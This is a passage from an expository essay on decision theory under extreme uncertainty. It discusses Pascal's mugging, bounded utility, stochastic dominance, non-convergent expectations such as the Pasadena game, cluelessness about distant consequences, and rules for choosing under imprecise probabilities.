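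Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, found in simulations that ordinary shrinkage can be less accurate than no correction if the true effects have very heavy tails, because it reduces the rare large effects too much. They therefore use a wider prior for an experiment with a large measured effect. With a prior mean of 0, they replace τ² in the formula for w with (v² + τ²)/4. The reduction in an estimate v is then

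4s²v / (v² + τ² + 4s²)

which approaches zero as v grows, if s stays the same. When the normal prior is correct, this hybrid method is less accurate than ordinary shrinkage.

Both methods were tested on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Compared with the raw estimates, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error in predicting the second result by 12%, and the hybrid method by 21%. The test measured forecast accuracy, so it does not show whether either method would have led Meta to choose better changes.

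The two methods give very different results for Karnofsky's extravagant claims. For an estimate of 100 with an error of 100 and a τ of 1, ordinary shrinkage gives 0.01 and the hybrid formula gives 20. This 2,000-fold difference comes entirely from the assumed prior, and an agent that has never seen an action with such a large effect has little evidence about which prior to use. Mudd and colleagues designed their formula for experiments with measured errors, not for claims like these.

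## Very small probabilities of very large utilities

Karnofsky and Kaas disagreed about large claims that rest on weak evidence. In Pascal's mugging, the mugger can make the claim as large as they like, and their word is the only evidence for it.

### The mugger's offer

In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a reward tomorrow. The wallet is worth 1 unit of utility to Pascal, the same as one happy day, and he values every further happy day as much as the first, without limit. The mugger says he has magical powers, and Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10^16) that he has them and would keep any promise he made. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days. This adds 10^18/10^16 = 100 to the expected utility of giving up the wallet, which is worth only 1, so Pascal hands it over.

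Bostrom credits the name "Pascal's mugging" to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people unless he gets five dollars. 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. 3^^^^3 is far larger still. Yudkowsky was worried about agents that use Solomonoff induction, which bases the probability of each hypothesis on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit in the program halves the probability. A very short program can specify 3^^^^3, so the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

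Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, but they disagree about where his reasoning goes wrong. He may have counted the mugger's reward and overlooked equally unlikely rewards for refusing, or he may have estimated the tiny probability badly. Better estimation can correct both of these mistakes. It can't help if his calculation is correct and expected utility is a bad guide in such cases, which may also be true. Branwen (2009), in *Notes on Pascal's mugging*, similarly separates a flaw in what the agent believes from the problem of how to treat improbable but enormous payoffs.

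### Rewards for refusing

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) continues the dialogue between Pascal and the mugger. A stranger asks Pascal what would happen if he refused. Another being might then give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing. Nobody has offered this, but Pascal has no obvious reason to think it less likely than the mugger keeping his word. On this view, the mugger tricks Pascal by mentioning one remote possibility and leaving out its counterparts.

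Suppose the reward has probability p if Pascal pays and q if he refuses. Then

D = 10^18 × (p − q) − 1

and paying is better only if p is greater than q by more than one in 10^18. If p is one in 10^16, q must therefore be within 1% of p for refusing to be right. If the mugger promised 10^30 days instead, the two probabilities could differ by no more than one in 10^30.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and objected that the probabilities would have to cancel exactly. Otherwise the tiny difference between them, multiplied by an enormous utility, would determine the choice. Readers of his post disagreed about which probability is larger. One saw no reason why refusing should make the threatened deaths more likely. Another answered that the mugger has said it will, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third pointed out that the mugger claims not to be an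 ordinary person, so the record of ordinary people may not apply.

Hiller and Hasan reply that a being with such powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so the demand is evidence against the powers. They also hold that Pascal has no reason to assign a greater total value to the remote rewards for paying than to those for refusing, so he may treat the two as equal. This is the weak point of their argument, because having no reason to favour either side is different from having a reason to think the two sides match to within 1%, and larger promises require closer matches.

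The proposal does not require ignoring small risks in general. A car journey slightly raises the chance of harm from climate change and has a smaller chance of doing good. The two do not cancel, so the driver should count the difference. Likewise, Pascal should step back from a mugger who might hit him, because stepping back makes a blow less likely.

### A probability that falls as the promise grows

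Pascal's other possible mistake is to name one probability for any promise the mugger might make. Earlier in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal gives perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would bring him ten times the contents of his wallet, but a much lower chance for 2,000 times. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger never objects to this reasoning. If the probability falls faster than the reward grows, larger promises have lower expected utility.

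In Hiller and Hasan's version, Pascal chooses a probability that, for large promises, falls only about as fast as the reward grows. He puts the chance of receiving x promised days at

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

so that a promise of x days is always worth less than a millionth of a day. The mugger then reveals that he has a boss. Whenever he promises x days, 2^x of his colleagues silently promise the same. Pascal had guessed that the mugger would promise x days with probability 1/2^x, and the number of colleagues cancels that factor. Every large value of x now adds almost a millionth to the expected utility of paying. There are infinitely many such values, so the total is infinite. It remains infinite if Pascal thinks there is only one chance in 10^18 that the colleagues exist.

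Pascal can respond with a probability that falls exponentially, but he chooses it only because it lets him keep his wallet. Solomonoff induction would give him an independent reason for his probabilities, but those probabilities fall too slowly. Yudkowsky considered also penalising hypotheses that require a lot of computation. He called this a hack that solves the problem, and asked whether such hypotheses really are less likely.

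### Planning for one's own mistakes

Even if the evidence determines the right probability, Pascal may misjudge it. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) has Pascal's friend Arnauld advise him to decide in advance how to treat tomorrow's muggers, allowing for errors he is likely to make.

Arnauld starts with two equally common types of mugger. The evidence supports a probability of one in 10^16 that the first type will keep a promise, and one in 10^20 that the second will. Pascal cannot tell them apart, so his estimate is randomly one of these two figures. The mugger asks for the estimate and promises just enough days to make the offer look worth 1.5. But the estimate carries no information about the mugger's type, so the correct probability is the average of the two figures, about 5 in 10^17, whichever one Pascal comes up with.

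| Pascal's estimate | Days promised | Apparent value of the offer | Value using the average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 1.5 | 7,500 |

The wallet is worth 1, so Pascal should refuse the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems less honest. This bizarre result follows from the model because a surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, and the mugger has set his promise to match that estimate.

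Pascal objects that if he knew his estimates were worthless, he would ignore them and use the average. Arnauld agrees, but replies that in real life Pascal can judge people's honesty to some extent, so he should pay some attention to his estimates and may be wrong about how much. The correction also gives little protection, because it only halves the value of an offer to a Pascal who estimates one in 10^16. The original offer would still be worth 50.

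In the second model, the estimate carries some information. Arnauld measures probabilities by their base-10 log odds, which for very small probabilities are practically the same as the power of ten, so one in 10^16 is −16. Before Pascal meets a mugger, his beliefs about the correct log odds follow a normal distribution with a mean of −16 and a standard deviation of 2. His estimate is the correct log odds plus a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, so it is as likely to make the probability ten times too high as ten times too low. These errors don't cancel when probabilities are averaged, because multiplying a probability by ten changes it by more than dividing it by ten does. For example, the average of 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14 is 3.7 times the middle figure.

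Russell concludes that Pascal should divide a probability estimate of one in 10^12 by 225. Pascal would then refuse an offer that looked worth 100 but accept one that looked worth 1,000. If his estimate is one in 10^20, he should instead multiply it by about 1,500, and would then accept an offer that looked worth only 0.001.

These factors do not follow from the model as Russell describes it. Ordinary shrinkage moves an estimate of −12 to a mean of −14.77, but the correct log odds remain uncertain, with a variance of 4 × 9/13 = 2.77. Averaging the probability over this uncertainty multiplies it by 10^(1.15 × 2.77), or about 1,500. Russell's figures match a calculation that mistakenly uses the reciprocal of the variance, 0.36. The table compares his figures with the factors his assumptions imply.

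| Pascal's estimate | Russell's adjustment | Adjustment his assumptions imply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^10 | Cut about 5,000-fold | Cut about 9-fold |
| 1 in 10^12 | Cut 225-fold | Raise about 2.6-fold |
| 1 in 10^20 | Raise about 1,500-fold | Raise about 900,000-fold |

Pascal's prior beliefs explain the difference. His median is one in 10^16, but the few muggers who deserve far more trust raise the average to about 4 in 10^12. He should raise any estimate below that average.

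The corrected figures strengthen Russell's conclusion that allowing for error changes which offers Pascal should accept but does not remove the problem. The discount is always finite, so a large enough promise can overcome it. But the figures weaken a practical suggestion in the dialogue. Arnauld imagines future donors choosing between nets that protect children from fever and speculative machines that might help far more people, and he thinks the log-odds model gives them a principled reason to scale down their estimates for long shots. With these assumptions, however, they should scale down only estimates that are higher than their prior average.

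### Why refusing has a price

If neither missing counterparts nor a bad estimate explains the problem, the remaining option is to reject the advice to maximise expected utility, or at least to reject Pascal's unlimited utilities. (An agent that sampled outcomes at random would almost certainly refuse to pay, but only because it would miss the reward.)

Suppose an agent is certain to receive one happy day. It can exchange this for a gamble with 99.9% of the probability and ten times the reward, and can repeat the exchange as often as it likes. Each exchange looks attractive, but after about 36,800 of them the agent has one chance in 10^16 of an enormous reward. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every theory must accept one of three problems. A reckless theory prefers the final gamble to the certain day. A timid theory at some point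 refuses to give up a little probability for a vastly larger reward. A non-transitive theory can prefer each gamble to the one before without preferring the final gamble to the certain day.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities. He argues that people who maximise expected utility in cases like the mugging will very probably end up poor for no good reason. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the idea to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 as a solution to the St Petersburg game.

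The main objection to ignoring very improbable outcomes is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely the agent describes it. Hiller and Hasan's mugger notes that he might knock Pascal out at any of countless moments in the next few seconds. The chance of a blow in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible, but Pascal would be foolish to ignore the threat. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that any rule for ignoring improbable states depends in this way on how the agent divides up the possibilities.

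The same difficulty arises over a series of choices. Suppose driving without a seat belt adds a one in 10 million chance of dying on each journey, and a driver ignores probabilities below one in a million. The driver then never has a reason to wear the belt, even though the added risk over 50,000 journeys is about 0.5%. The driver could evaluate all the journeys together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* does this when it treats wearing a seat belt as a way to reduce an overall risk. But then the decision depends on how many journeys the driver groups together, and the rule gives no way to choose that number.

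A more careful version, tail discounting, ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small share of probability at each end. This avoids having to decide how finely to describe each outcome. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind, even one whose threshold varies with the context, either gives verdicts much like those it was meant to avoid or produces cyclic preferences.

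### Limited utility

If utility has an upper limit M, the mugger cannot promise more than M. Pascal then has no reason to pay if M is below 10^16, but a higher limit would not protect him from this mugger.

Pascal could consistently have a utility function that levels off. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, notes that someone who cares only about saving lives can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions without maximising the expected number saved. The person need only maximise the expectation of some function that rises with that number, and the function may level off. Pascal's problem arises because he also insists that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000.

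The price is timidity near the limit. Suppose the utility of n happy days is

u(n) = 1,000,000 × (1 − e^(−n/1,000,000))

The first day has a utility of almost exactly 1, and no number of days has a utility above a million. The mugger's offer is now worth at most one ten-billionth of a day, so Pascal refuses. But 10 million days for certain have a utility of about 999,955, while a 99.99% chance of any larger number has an expected utility of at most 999,900. Pascal would therefore turn down any larger number of days, in favor of the certain 10 million, if it came with one chance in 10,000 of getting nothing. This may be reasonable for somebody choosing a lifespan. It is harder to defend when each unit is another person's life, because the last person saved has as much to gain as the first.

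### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney looks for a rule that requires sensible gambles and permits people to refuse the mugger. Option A stochastically dominates option B if A is at least as likely as B to reach each level of utility, and more likely to reach at least one. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket does worse on heads, but it dominates the first because it has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying $2.

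Almost every decision theory forbids choosing a dominated option. Tarsney proposes forbidding nothing else. This seems far too permissive, because it allows an agent to choose a 51% chance of saving ten lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. The second option does not dominate the first, which is slightly more likely to save someone.

However, the agent may also be unsure how much value the world contains apart from the choice. If the agent cares about the total, it should compare totals that include this background. Suppose a gamble saves two lives or costs one, with equal probability, and the alternative is to do nothing. The gamble raises the total from below x to at least x if it succeeds and the background is between x − 2 and x. It lowers the total from at least x to below x if it fails and the background is between x and x + 1. The gamble therefore dominates if, for every x,

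0.5 × P > 0.5 × P

The first interval is twice as wide as the second. The inequality always holds if the background's probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of 3. A widely spread distribution meets this condition if its tails fall exponentially or more slowly. No normal distribution meets it, however wide, because its density falls by a larger and larger factor over that distance further into the tails.

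*Exceeding Expectations* proves that any option with a higher expected value will dominate if the background has the right kind of tails and enough spread. It also proves that dominance needs much more spread when the option's advantage depends on a tiny probability. One of the paper's illustrations uses a background with exponential tails and a 95% chance of being within 500 lives of its average. Suppose that, in a mugging, an agent with this background can give up one life's worth of value for a probability p of an enormous reward. In the lower tail, giving up that value raises the chance of falling short of a given total by about 1/167 of that chance, and the reward can lower the chance by at most a share p. Accepting is therefore dominant only if p is above about 0.6%, however large the reward.

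This lets people refuse the mugger without setting an arbitrary threshold, but the protection weakens as background uncertainty grows. With the same kind of tails and a spread of s, the critical probability is about 1/s. For it to fall below one in 10^16, s has to exceed 10^16 happy days, which is roughly what 8 billion people would experience in 3,400 years if they were always happy. A Pascal who cared about everybody's happiness and was that unsure about the future would have to pay. *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* presents this as a point in favour of long shots, which can stochastically dominate the alternatives if we are extremely unsure how much value there is in the universe. Tarsney also has to defend the odd result that uncertainty about matters the agent cannot affect changes what the agent is required to do.

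Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd that the theory leaves two options unranked whenever neither dominates the other. He would keep expected utility and use dominance only when expected values fail, which can happen because the sum is infinite or has no definite value.

### When the sum does not converge

The problem may arise even without a mugger. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) proved that an agent with unlimited utilities can fail to have a finite expected utility for any untested action. The agent has a computable utility function and considers every computable hypothesis that fits what it has observed. It gives each hypothesis a probability no lower than some positive, computable minimum, such as 1/2^n for the nth program on a list.

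Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs on the list produces. B eventually overtakes every function a computer can calculate, and does so infinitely often. The reason is that if some computable function stayed ahead of B, a program could look up its own position on the list and print a number larger than B allows at that position. The minimum probabilities are computable, so B(n) exceeds one divided by the relevant minimum infinitely often. Because utility is unlimited, for each of these cases there is a hypothesis under which the action's utility is at least B(n) in size. That hypothesis contributes a term of

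probability × utility ≥ 1

in size. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot settle on a finite value. With a computable utility function, such an agent's expected utilities converge if and only if utility is bounded.

In a 2009 sequel, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc extended the result to whole policies for an agent that keeps acting and observing. If utility is computable, depends only on what the agent perceives, and has no upper or lower bound, every policy has an undefined expected utility, so the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies. The paper lists several ways to avoid this, including valuing things other than the agent's own perceptions, using a utility function that no computer can calculate, and considering fewer hypotheses. De Blanc suggests that bounding utility may be simplest, but this brings back the problem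 of timidity.

### The Pasadena game

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced a simpler example in 2004. In the Pasadena game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If this happens on toss n, the game pays 2^n/n when n is odd and costs the player 2^n/n when n is even. The probability of stopping on toss n is 1/2^n, so the terms of the expected utility are

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

This is the series from the LessWrong comment about partial sums. It adds up to 0.69 in this order, to 1.24 with three positive terms for every negative one, and to −0.11 with one positive term for every five negative ones. An agent deciding whether to play could therefore get a positive or negative total from the same terms, depending on their order. The positive terms alone sum to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity, so a suitable order can produce any total.

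Decision theory does not specify an order for the outcomes, so the game has no expected utility. In *Complex Expectations*, Hajek and Nover report Terrence Fine's proof that any finite value for the game is consistent with the standard axioms.

They also introduced the Altadena game, which pays 1 more than the Pasadena game in every state. It has no expected utility either, but Colyvan's relative expectation theory, which sums the state-by-state differences, ranks it above the Pasadena game, just as it ranked the two versions of the St Petersburg game.

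| First tails on toss | Probability | Pasadena pays | Altadena pays | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −3 | 1/16 |

Here D is Altadena's advantage. Its contributions are all positive and add up to 1 in any order. Besides reducing noise, direct comparison can therefore yield a definite value for D when neither total has one.

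### Where relative expectation fails

Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, identifies three kinds of case that Colyvan's rule cannot settle. In the first, the choice changes the probabilities of the states. Suppose an agent can bet 2 or 1 on a coin landing tails. If the agent makes the larger bet, a friend will toss a coin that lands tails two thirds of the time, and otherwise the friend will toss a fair one. The larger bet has an expected utility of 2/3 and the smaller one has 0. But relative expectation multiplies each difference by a single probability, and here each state has two. (An agent can avoid this by describing states that specify how each coin would land.)

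The second problem is more serious. Suppose separate coins determine the results of the Altadena and Pasadena games. Most people would still prefer Altadena. But any result of one game can now occur with any result of the other, so the positive differences in payoff, weighted by probability, sum to infinity, and the negative ones sum to minus infinity. Relative expectation therefore can't rank the games, even though each game has the same payoffs and probabilities as before.

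The third case is a choice between playing the Pasadena game and doing nothing. In each state, the two options differ by the game's payoff, so subtracting gives the same series again.

### Lining up outcomes by rank

Meacham solves the first two problems by ignoring which states produce the outcomes. He arranges each action's outcomes from worst to best, gives each outcome a width equal to its probability, and subtracts one arrangement from the other. If a(x) and b(x) are the utilities at position x, where x runs from 0 to 1, then

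D = integral from 0 to 1 of [a(x) − b(x)] dx

The table shows the calculation for the two bets.

| Position | Larger bet | Smaller bet | Width × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | −2 | −1 | −1/3 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The total is 2/3, which equals the difference in expected utility. When the games use separate coins, every Altadena outcome is 1 higher than a Pasadena outcome with the same probability. The two arrangements therefore differ by 1 at every position, so D is again 1.

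Meacham adds a method from the philosopher Kenny Easwaran to decide whether the Pasadena game is better than nothing. The agent leaves out all utility differences larger than some limit, then lets the limit grow. For the Pasadena game the result approaches 0.69, so the agent should play. The method includes a check that shifting all the utilities by the same amount would not distort the result.

Philosophers dispute whether the game is worth 0.69. Easwaran's earlier paper, *Strong and weak expectations* (2008), defended valuing the game by the long-run average payoff of repeated plays, although that average converges only in a weak sense. Alexander's *Expectations and choiceworthiness* (2011) uses a modified version of the game to argue that such a value can be a very poor guide to a single play. Meacham allows sceptics to leave out this part of the theory and keep the rest.

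His full theory also covers cases where the running total stays positive but never settles on a value. For example, if the total keeps moving between 1 and 2 as the limit grows, the agent should still choose the action that is ahead, because the total's sign doesn't change.

### The costs of comparing by rank

The theory always favours a stochastically dominant option. Strangely, this implies that a bet can be unfavourable even though it is fair for every prize the agent might stake. Suppose a St Petersburg game pays 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. The agent can keep whatever it wins or toss another coin for double or nothing. Double or nothing pays 0 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. It differs only in replacing a half chance of 1 with a half chance of 0, so it is worse by 1/2.

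If one such bet doubles the prize on heads and another doubles it on tails, the average of their payoffs in each state is exactly the original prize, so their average is better than either bet. Meacham accepts this. He argues that we believe an average must lie between the things it averages because we have met only finite cases, and that it matters more that two actions with the same probabilities of the same utilities have the same status.

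Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane challenged that principle in 2009. If losing either of the two bets pays 1 instead of 0, each bet has exactly the same probabilities of the same prizes as the original game, so under the principle an agent may not prefer any of the three to another. But together the two bets always pay 1 more than twice the original game's prize. If equally good games always remained equally good when added and subtracted, a certain gain of 1 would be worth nothing.

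Meacham replies that having no preference between two options does not always mean they are equally good. The difference between two of these games can have no definite value, and then it may be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to zero. This blocks the proof, but it also means that an agent with no preference between A and B, and none between B and C, may still prefer A to C.

Comparing by rank also requires more information than comparing state by state. To compare the Altadena and Pasadena games state by state, an agent needs to know only that the Altadena game always pays 1 more. To rank each game's outcomes from worst to best, it would need to know the probability of every payoff. A bounded agent should therefore use state-by-state differences when they show which option is better, and rank outcomes when the options' payoffs can't be matched state by state.

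Even then, some pairs of actions remain unranked. Suppose an agent can either do nothing or play a game. In the game, the agent tosses a coin until it lands tails, on toss n, and then tosses it once more to determine whether the agent wins or loses 2^(n+1). The expected gain and the expected loss are both infinite, and Easwaran's method does not give the game a stable value. Meacham's theory permits either choice, and he leaves open whether a better theory could rank the two.

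## When the sign cannot be determined

Infinite totals can prevent an agent from ranking two actions. More often, D is finite, but the possible error in the agent's estimate of D is larger than the estimate, and further thought will not reduce that error.

Suppose an agent estimates that D, A's lead in expected utility, is 1. If the error is at most 2, D lies between −1 and 3. This is a near-tie, and choosing A loses at most 1. If the error could be as large as 100, D lies between −99 and 101, and choosing A could lose as much as 99. The two cases differ in whether a small bonus for A settles the choice. Adding 2 to A's utility makes D at least 1 in the first case. In the second, D would lie between −97 and 103, so the agent still would not know its sign.

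A range this wide can arise because the agent has definite probabilities but cannot finish calculating the exact D they imply. It can also arise because the evidence is too limited to support definite probabilities, so even an unlimited calculation would yield only a range. Philosophers have written mostly about the second problem, but a bounded agent often has both.

### Effects nobody can foresee

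In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we are clueless about nearly all the consequences of what we do. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* explain, many acts influence who will be born, and those people go on to influence others for as long as there are people, so the consequences we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves uses the example of helping an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which child a couple conceives. The effects persist because each new person does things that the other possible child would not have done. They also do not actually cancel out. If an act has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1, the size of their total typically grows with the square root of n. For a million effects, it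 is typically about 800. If the help itself is worth 1, helping then leads to the better outcome only 50.04% of the time.

Greaves replies that the choice depends on expected utility, where these effects do cancel. Take two possible futures, E and F. Together they contribute to D

[p(E if she helps, F if not) − p(F if she helps, E if not)] × [u(E) − u(F)]

For any story in which helping leads to the birth of a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. Because the two probabilities are equal, these stories contribute nothing to the difference in expected utility, D, which is still 1. The philosopher Fred Feldman had objected that nobody could estimate the expected utility of either act. Greaves answers that nobody needs to, because comparing the acts requires only the difference between their expected utilities.

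Lenman rejects this kind of reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, which requires an agent to consider two possibilities equally probable if it has no more evidence for one than for the other. The unrestricted principle contradicts itself. If all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the principle gives red a probability of one half when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", and one tenth when they are red and nine other colours. Greaves agrees but thinks some restricted version must be true, since we rightly give heads a probability of one half when we know nothing about a coin. She admits that nobody has yet stated the restriction precisely.

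### When do unexamined terms cancel?

Greaves calls the old woman's case simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, the agent has some reasons to think that the unexamined effects favour A, other reasons to think that they favour B, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. Saving children also changes the size of the population, which may be good or bad, and foreign funding may reduce the pressure on governments to provide health care. These effects could outweigh the benefit to the children. The arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few, so the agent cannot appeal to symmetry to cancel them.

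Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, think exact symmetry is rare even in everyday choices. Someone who gets up early will probably get more done, which could influence the distant future in ways a person can begin to list. It would be a striking coincidence if all these influences balanced. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* goes further and argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails.

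A bounded agent can test for symmetry by swapping the two actions in the story. If its evidence supports the swapped story equally well, it can leave the effect out of D. An agent that has not looked for a difference has not passed this test, and near-equality may not be enough when the stakes are very large, as in Pascal's mugging. The unexamined effects need to balance only in expectation, which the swap can establish in the old woman's case but not for the bed nets.

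### Comparing under a set of probabilities

When the evidence supports several probability functions equally well, Greaves suggests representing the agent's beliefs by all of them. Each function assigns an action its own expected utility, so the action has a range of expected utilities instead of one.

Suppose the expected utility of A ranges from 3 to 9 and that of B from 2 to 8. A may be better under every function in the set even though the ranges overlap from 3 to 8. For example, A might yield 9 and B 8 if some event occurs, and A 3 and B 2 if it does not. If the event has probability q, the expected utilities are 3 + 6q and 2 + 6q, so the difference D is 1 whatever q is.

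Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for choosing with such a set. Interval dominance is a form of separate estimation, and maximality a form of direct comparison:

- Interval dominance: A beats B if the lowest value of EU(A) is above the highest value of EU(B).
- Maximality: A beats B if the lowest value of EU(A) − EU(B) is above zero.

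In the example, interval dominance does not rank the actions, because A's lower bound of 3 is below the other action's upper bound of 8. Maximality correctly ranks A higher, because it compares the actions under one function at a time, so their shared uncertainty cancels.

Troffaes illustrates the rules with a coin whose probability of heads is somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70. The agent has six options.

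| Option | Heads | Tails | Range of expected utility | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | Best under some functions |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | Best under some functions |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | Best under some functions |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | Loses by interval dominance |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Unbeaten, but never best |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Loses by maximality |

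Interval dominance eliminates only option 4, which can never reach the 2.35 that option 5 guarantees. Maximality also eliminates option 6, because option 1 beats it by at least 0.02 under every function. E-admissibility is stricter. It keeps only options that are best under at least one function, so it also eliminates option 5. An agent that picks option 2 with probability one fifth and option 3 otherwise expects 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is more than option 5 gives. With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree.

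Maximality takes more computation than interval dominance. For n options, interval dominance needs 2n calculations of a highest or lowest value, and maximality needs up to n² − n. For a hundred options, that is 200 against up to 9,900. Maximality also eliminates every option that interval dominance eliminates, so Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a quick first filter. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, found that this filter helped only one of three algorithms. Their new algorithm, which ran without the filter, was the fastest in every test.

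### Outcomes the agent has not thought of

A set of probabilities still covers only outcomes that the agent can describe. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that someone who cares about all consequences, however distant, cannot conceive of many of the relevant futures. An estimate of expected value would have to account for these futures explicitly, and DiGiovanni thinks that once it does, we cannot say which of two strategies is better.

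The farmer could choose a crop early by making an allowance for unexamined states, but unawareness also makes that kind of allowance hard to set. Suppose the agent gives all the outcomes it has missed a total probability of 0.1. If they could favour either action by 1,000, they could move D by 100 in either direction. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) says there is no principled way to choose that probability. It also lists plans that could backfire in ways that are easy to overlook. Reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon.

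People sometimes discover considerations that reverse an earlier judgement, and these discoveries are evidence about what else they have missed. This is a reason to doubt that unknown outcomes are as likely to help as to harm, and so that the agent should expect them to cancel. But the discoveries point in several directions, as in complex cluelessness, which makes it difficult to know how to adjust for them. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill accept that probabilities about the far future may be imprecise, but doubt that any plausible amount of imprecision undermines the case for trying to improve it. Kollin and colleagues find this overconfident. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, which invited replies to DiGiovanni in a 2026 forum contest, stated that there was still "no definitive critique".

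The argument is strongest for an agent that counts every consequence for all time. A farmer who cares about the next ten harvests is also unaware of some possibilities, but old records show how often something unforeseen ruined a crop and how much was lost. The farmer can use those records to set a rough limit on what the missing outcomes could add to D.

### Choosing without a verdict

Kollin and colleagues work through an example adapted from Mogensen in which a donor can buy bed nets or grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise catch malaria, and the wish is worth 1. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they do not. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor grants the wish, but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor buys nets, since saving lives may increase the population. The wish therefore has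 an expected utility of 6, and the nets have one anywhere from −60 to 15. D, the nets' advantage in expected utility, runs from −66 to 9, so neither option beats the other.

The most permissive rule, maximality, lets the donor choose either. It never contradicts a comparison that the evidence settles, and it needs no further assumptions, but it can permit far too much. Thorstad and Mogensen object that if the distant effects of every act are uncertain enough, a person may spend the day poisoning pigeons in the park instead of going to work. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen (2020) finds that maximality conflicts with many of the rankings of causes proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Stricter rules have problems too. Requiring an act to be best under every function often leaves no permissible act, and a rule based only on the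 worst case, or on a mixture of the worst and best cases, ignores all the others.

A series of arbitrary choices can also leave an agent with a worse outcome than it started with. Suppose the donor has chosen the nets, switches to the wish, and then accepts an offer to switch back to nets that do 1 unit less good. Neither switch goes against a verdict, yet the donor ends up with something certainly worse than the original nets. Kollin and colleagues avoid this with a rule from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. An agent following it rules out any plan whose result is worse than that of another plan it could carry out. The donor may still switch to the wish, but not back to the poorer nets. To apply the rule, a bounded agent has to keep track of the options it has turned down.

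The donor could instead settle on one best-guess probability and maximise expected utility. D then has a definite value, so the donor's preferences cannot form a cycle. The philosopher John Broome recommends this, and Greaves allows that it may be right. The objection is that the choice can depend on distinctions nobody can make. The nets are better if the probability of depletion is below 0.36, so a guess of 0.35 favours the nets and a guess of 0.37 favours the wish. Thorstad and Mogensen make the same point about far smaller probabilities, where a person would have to tell one in 10^14 from one in 10^16.

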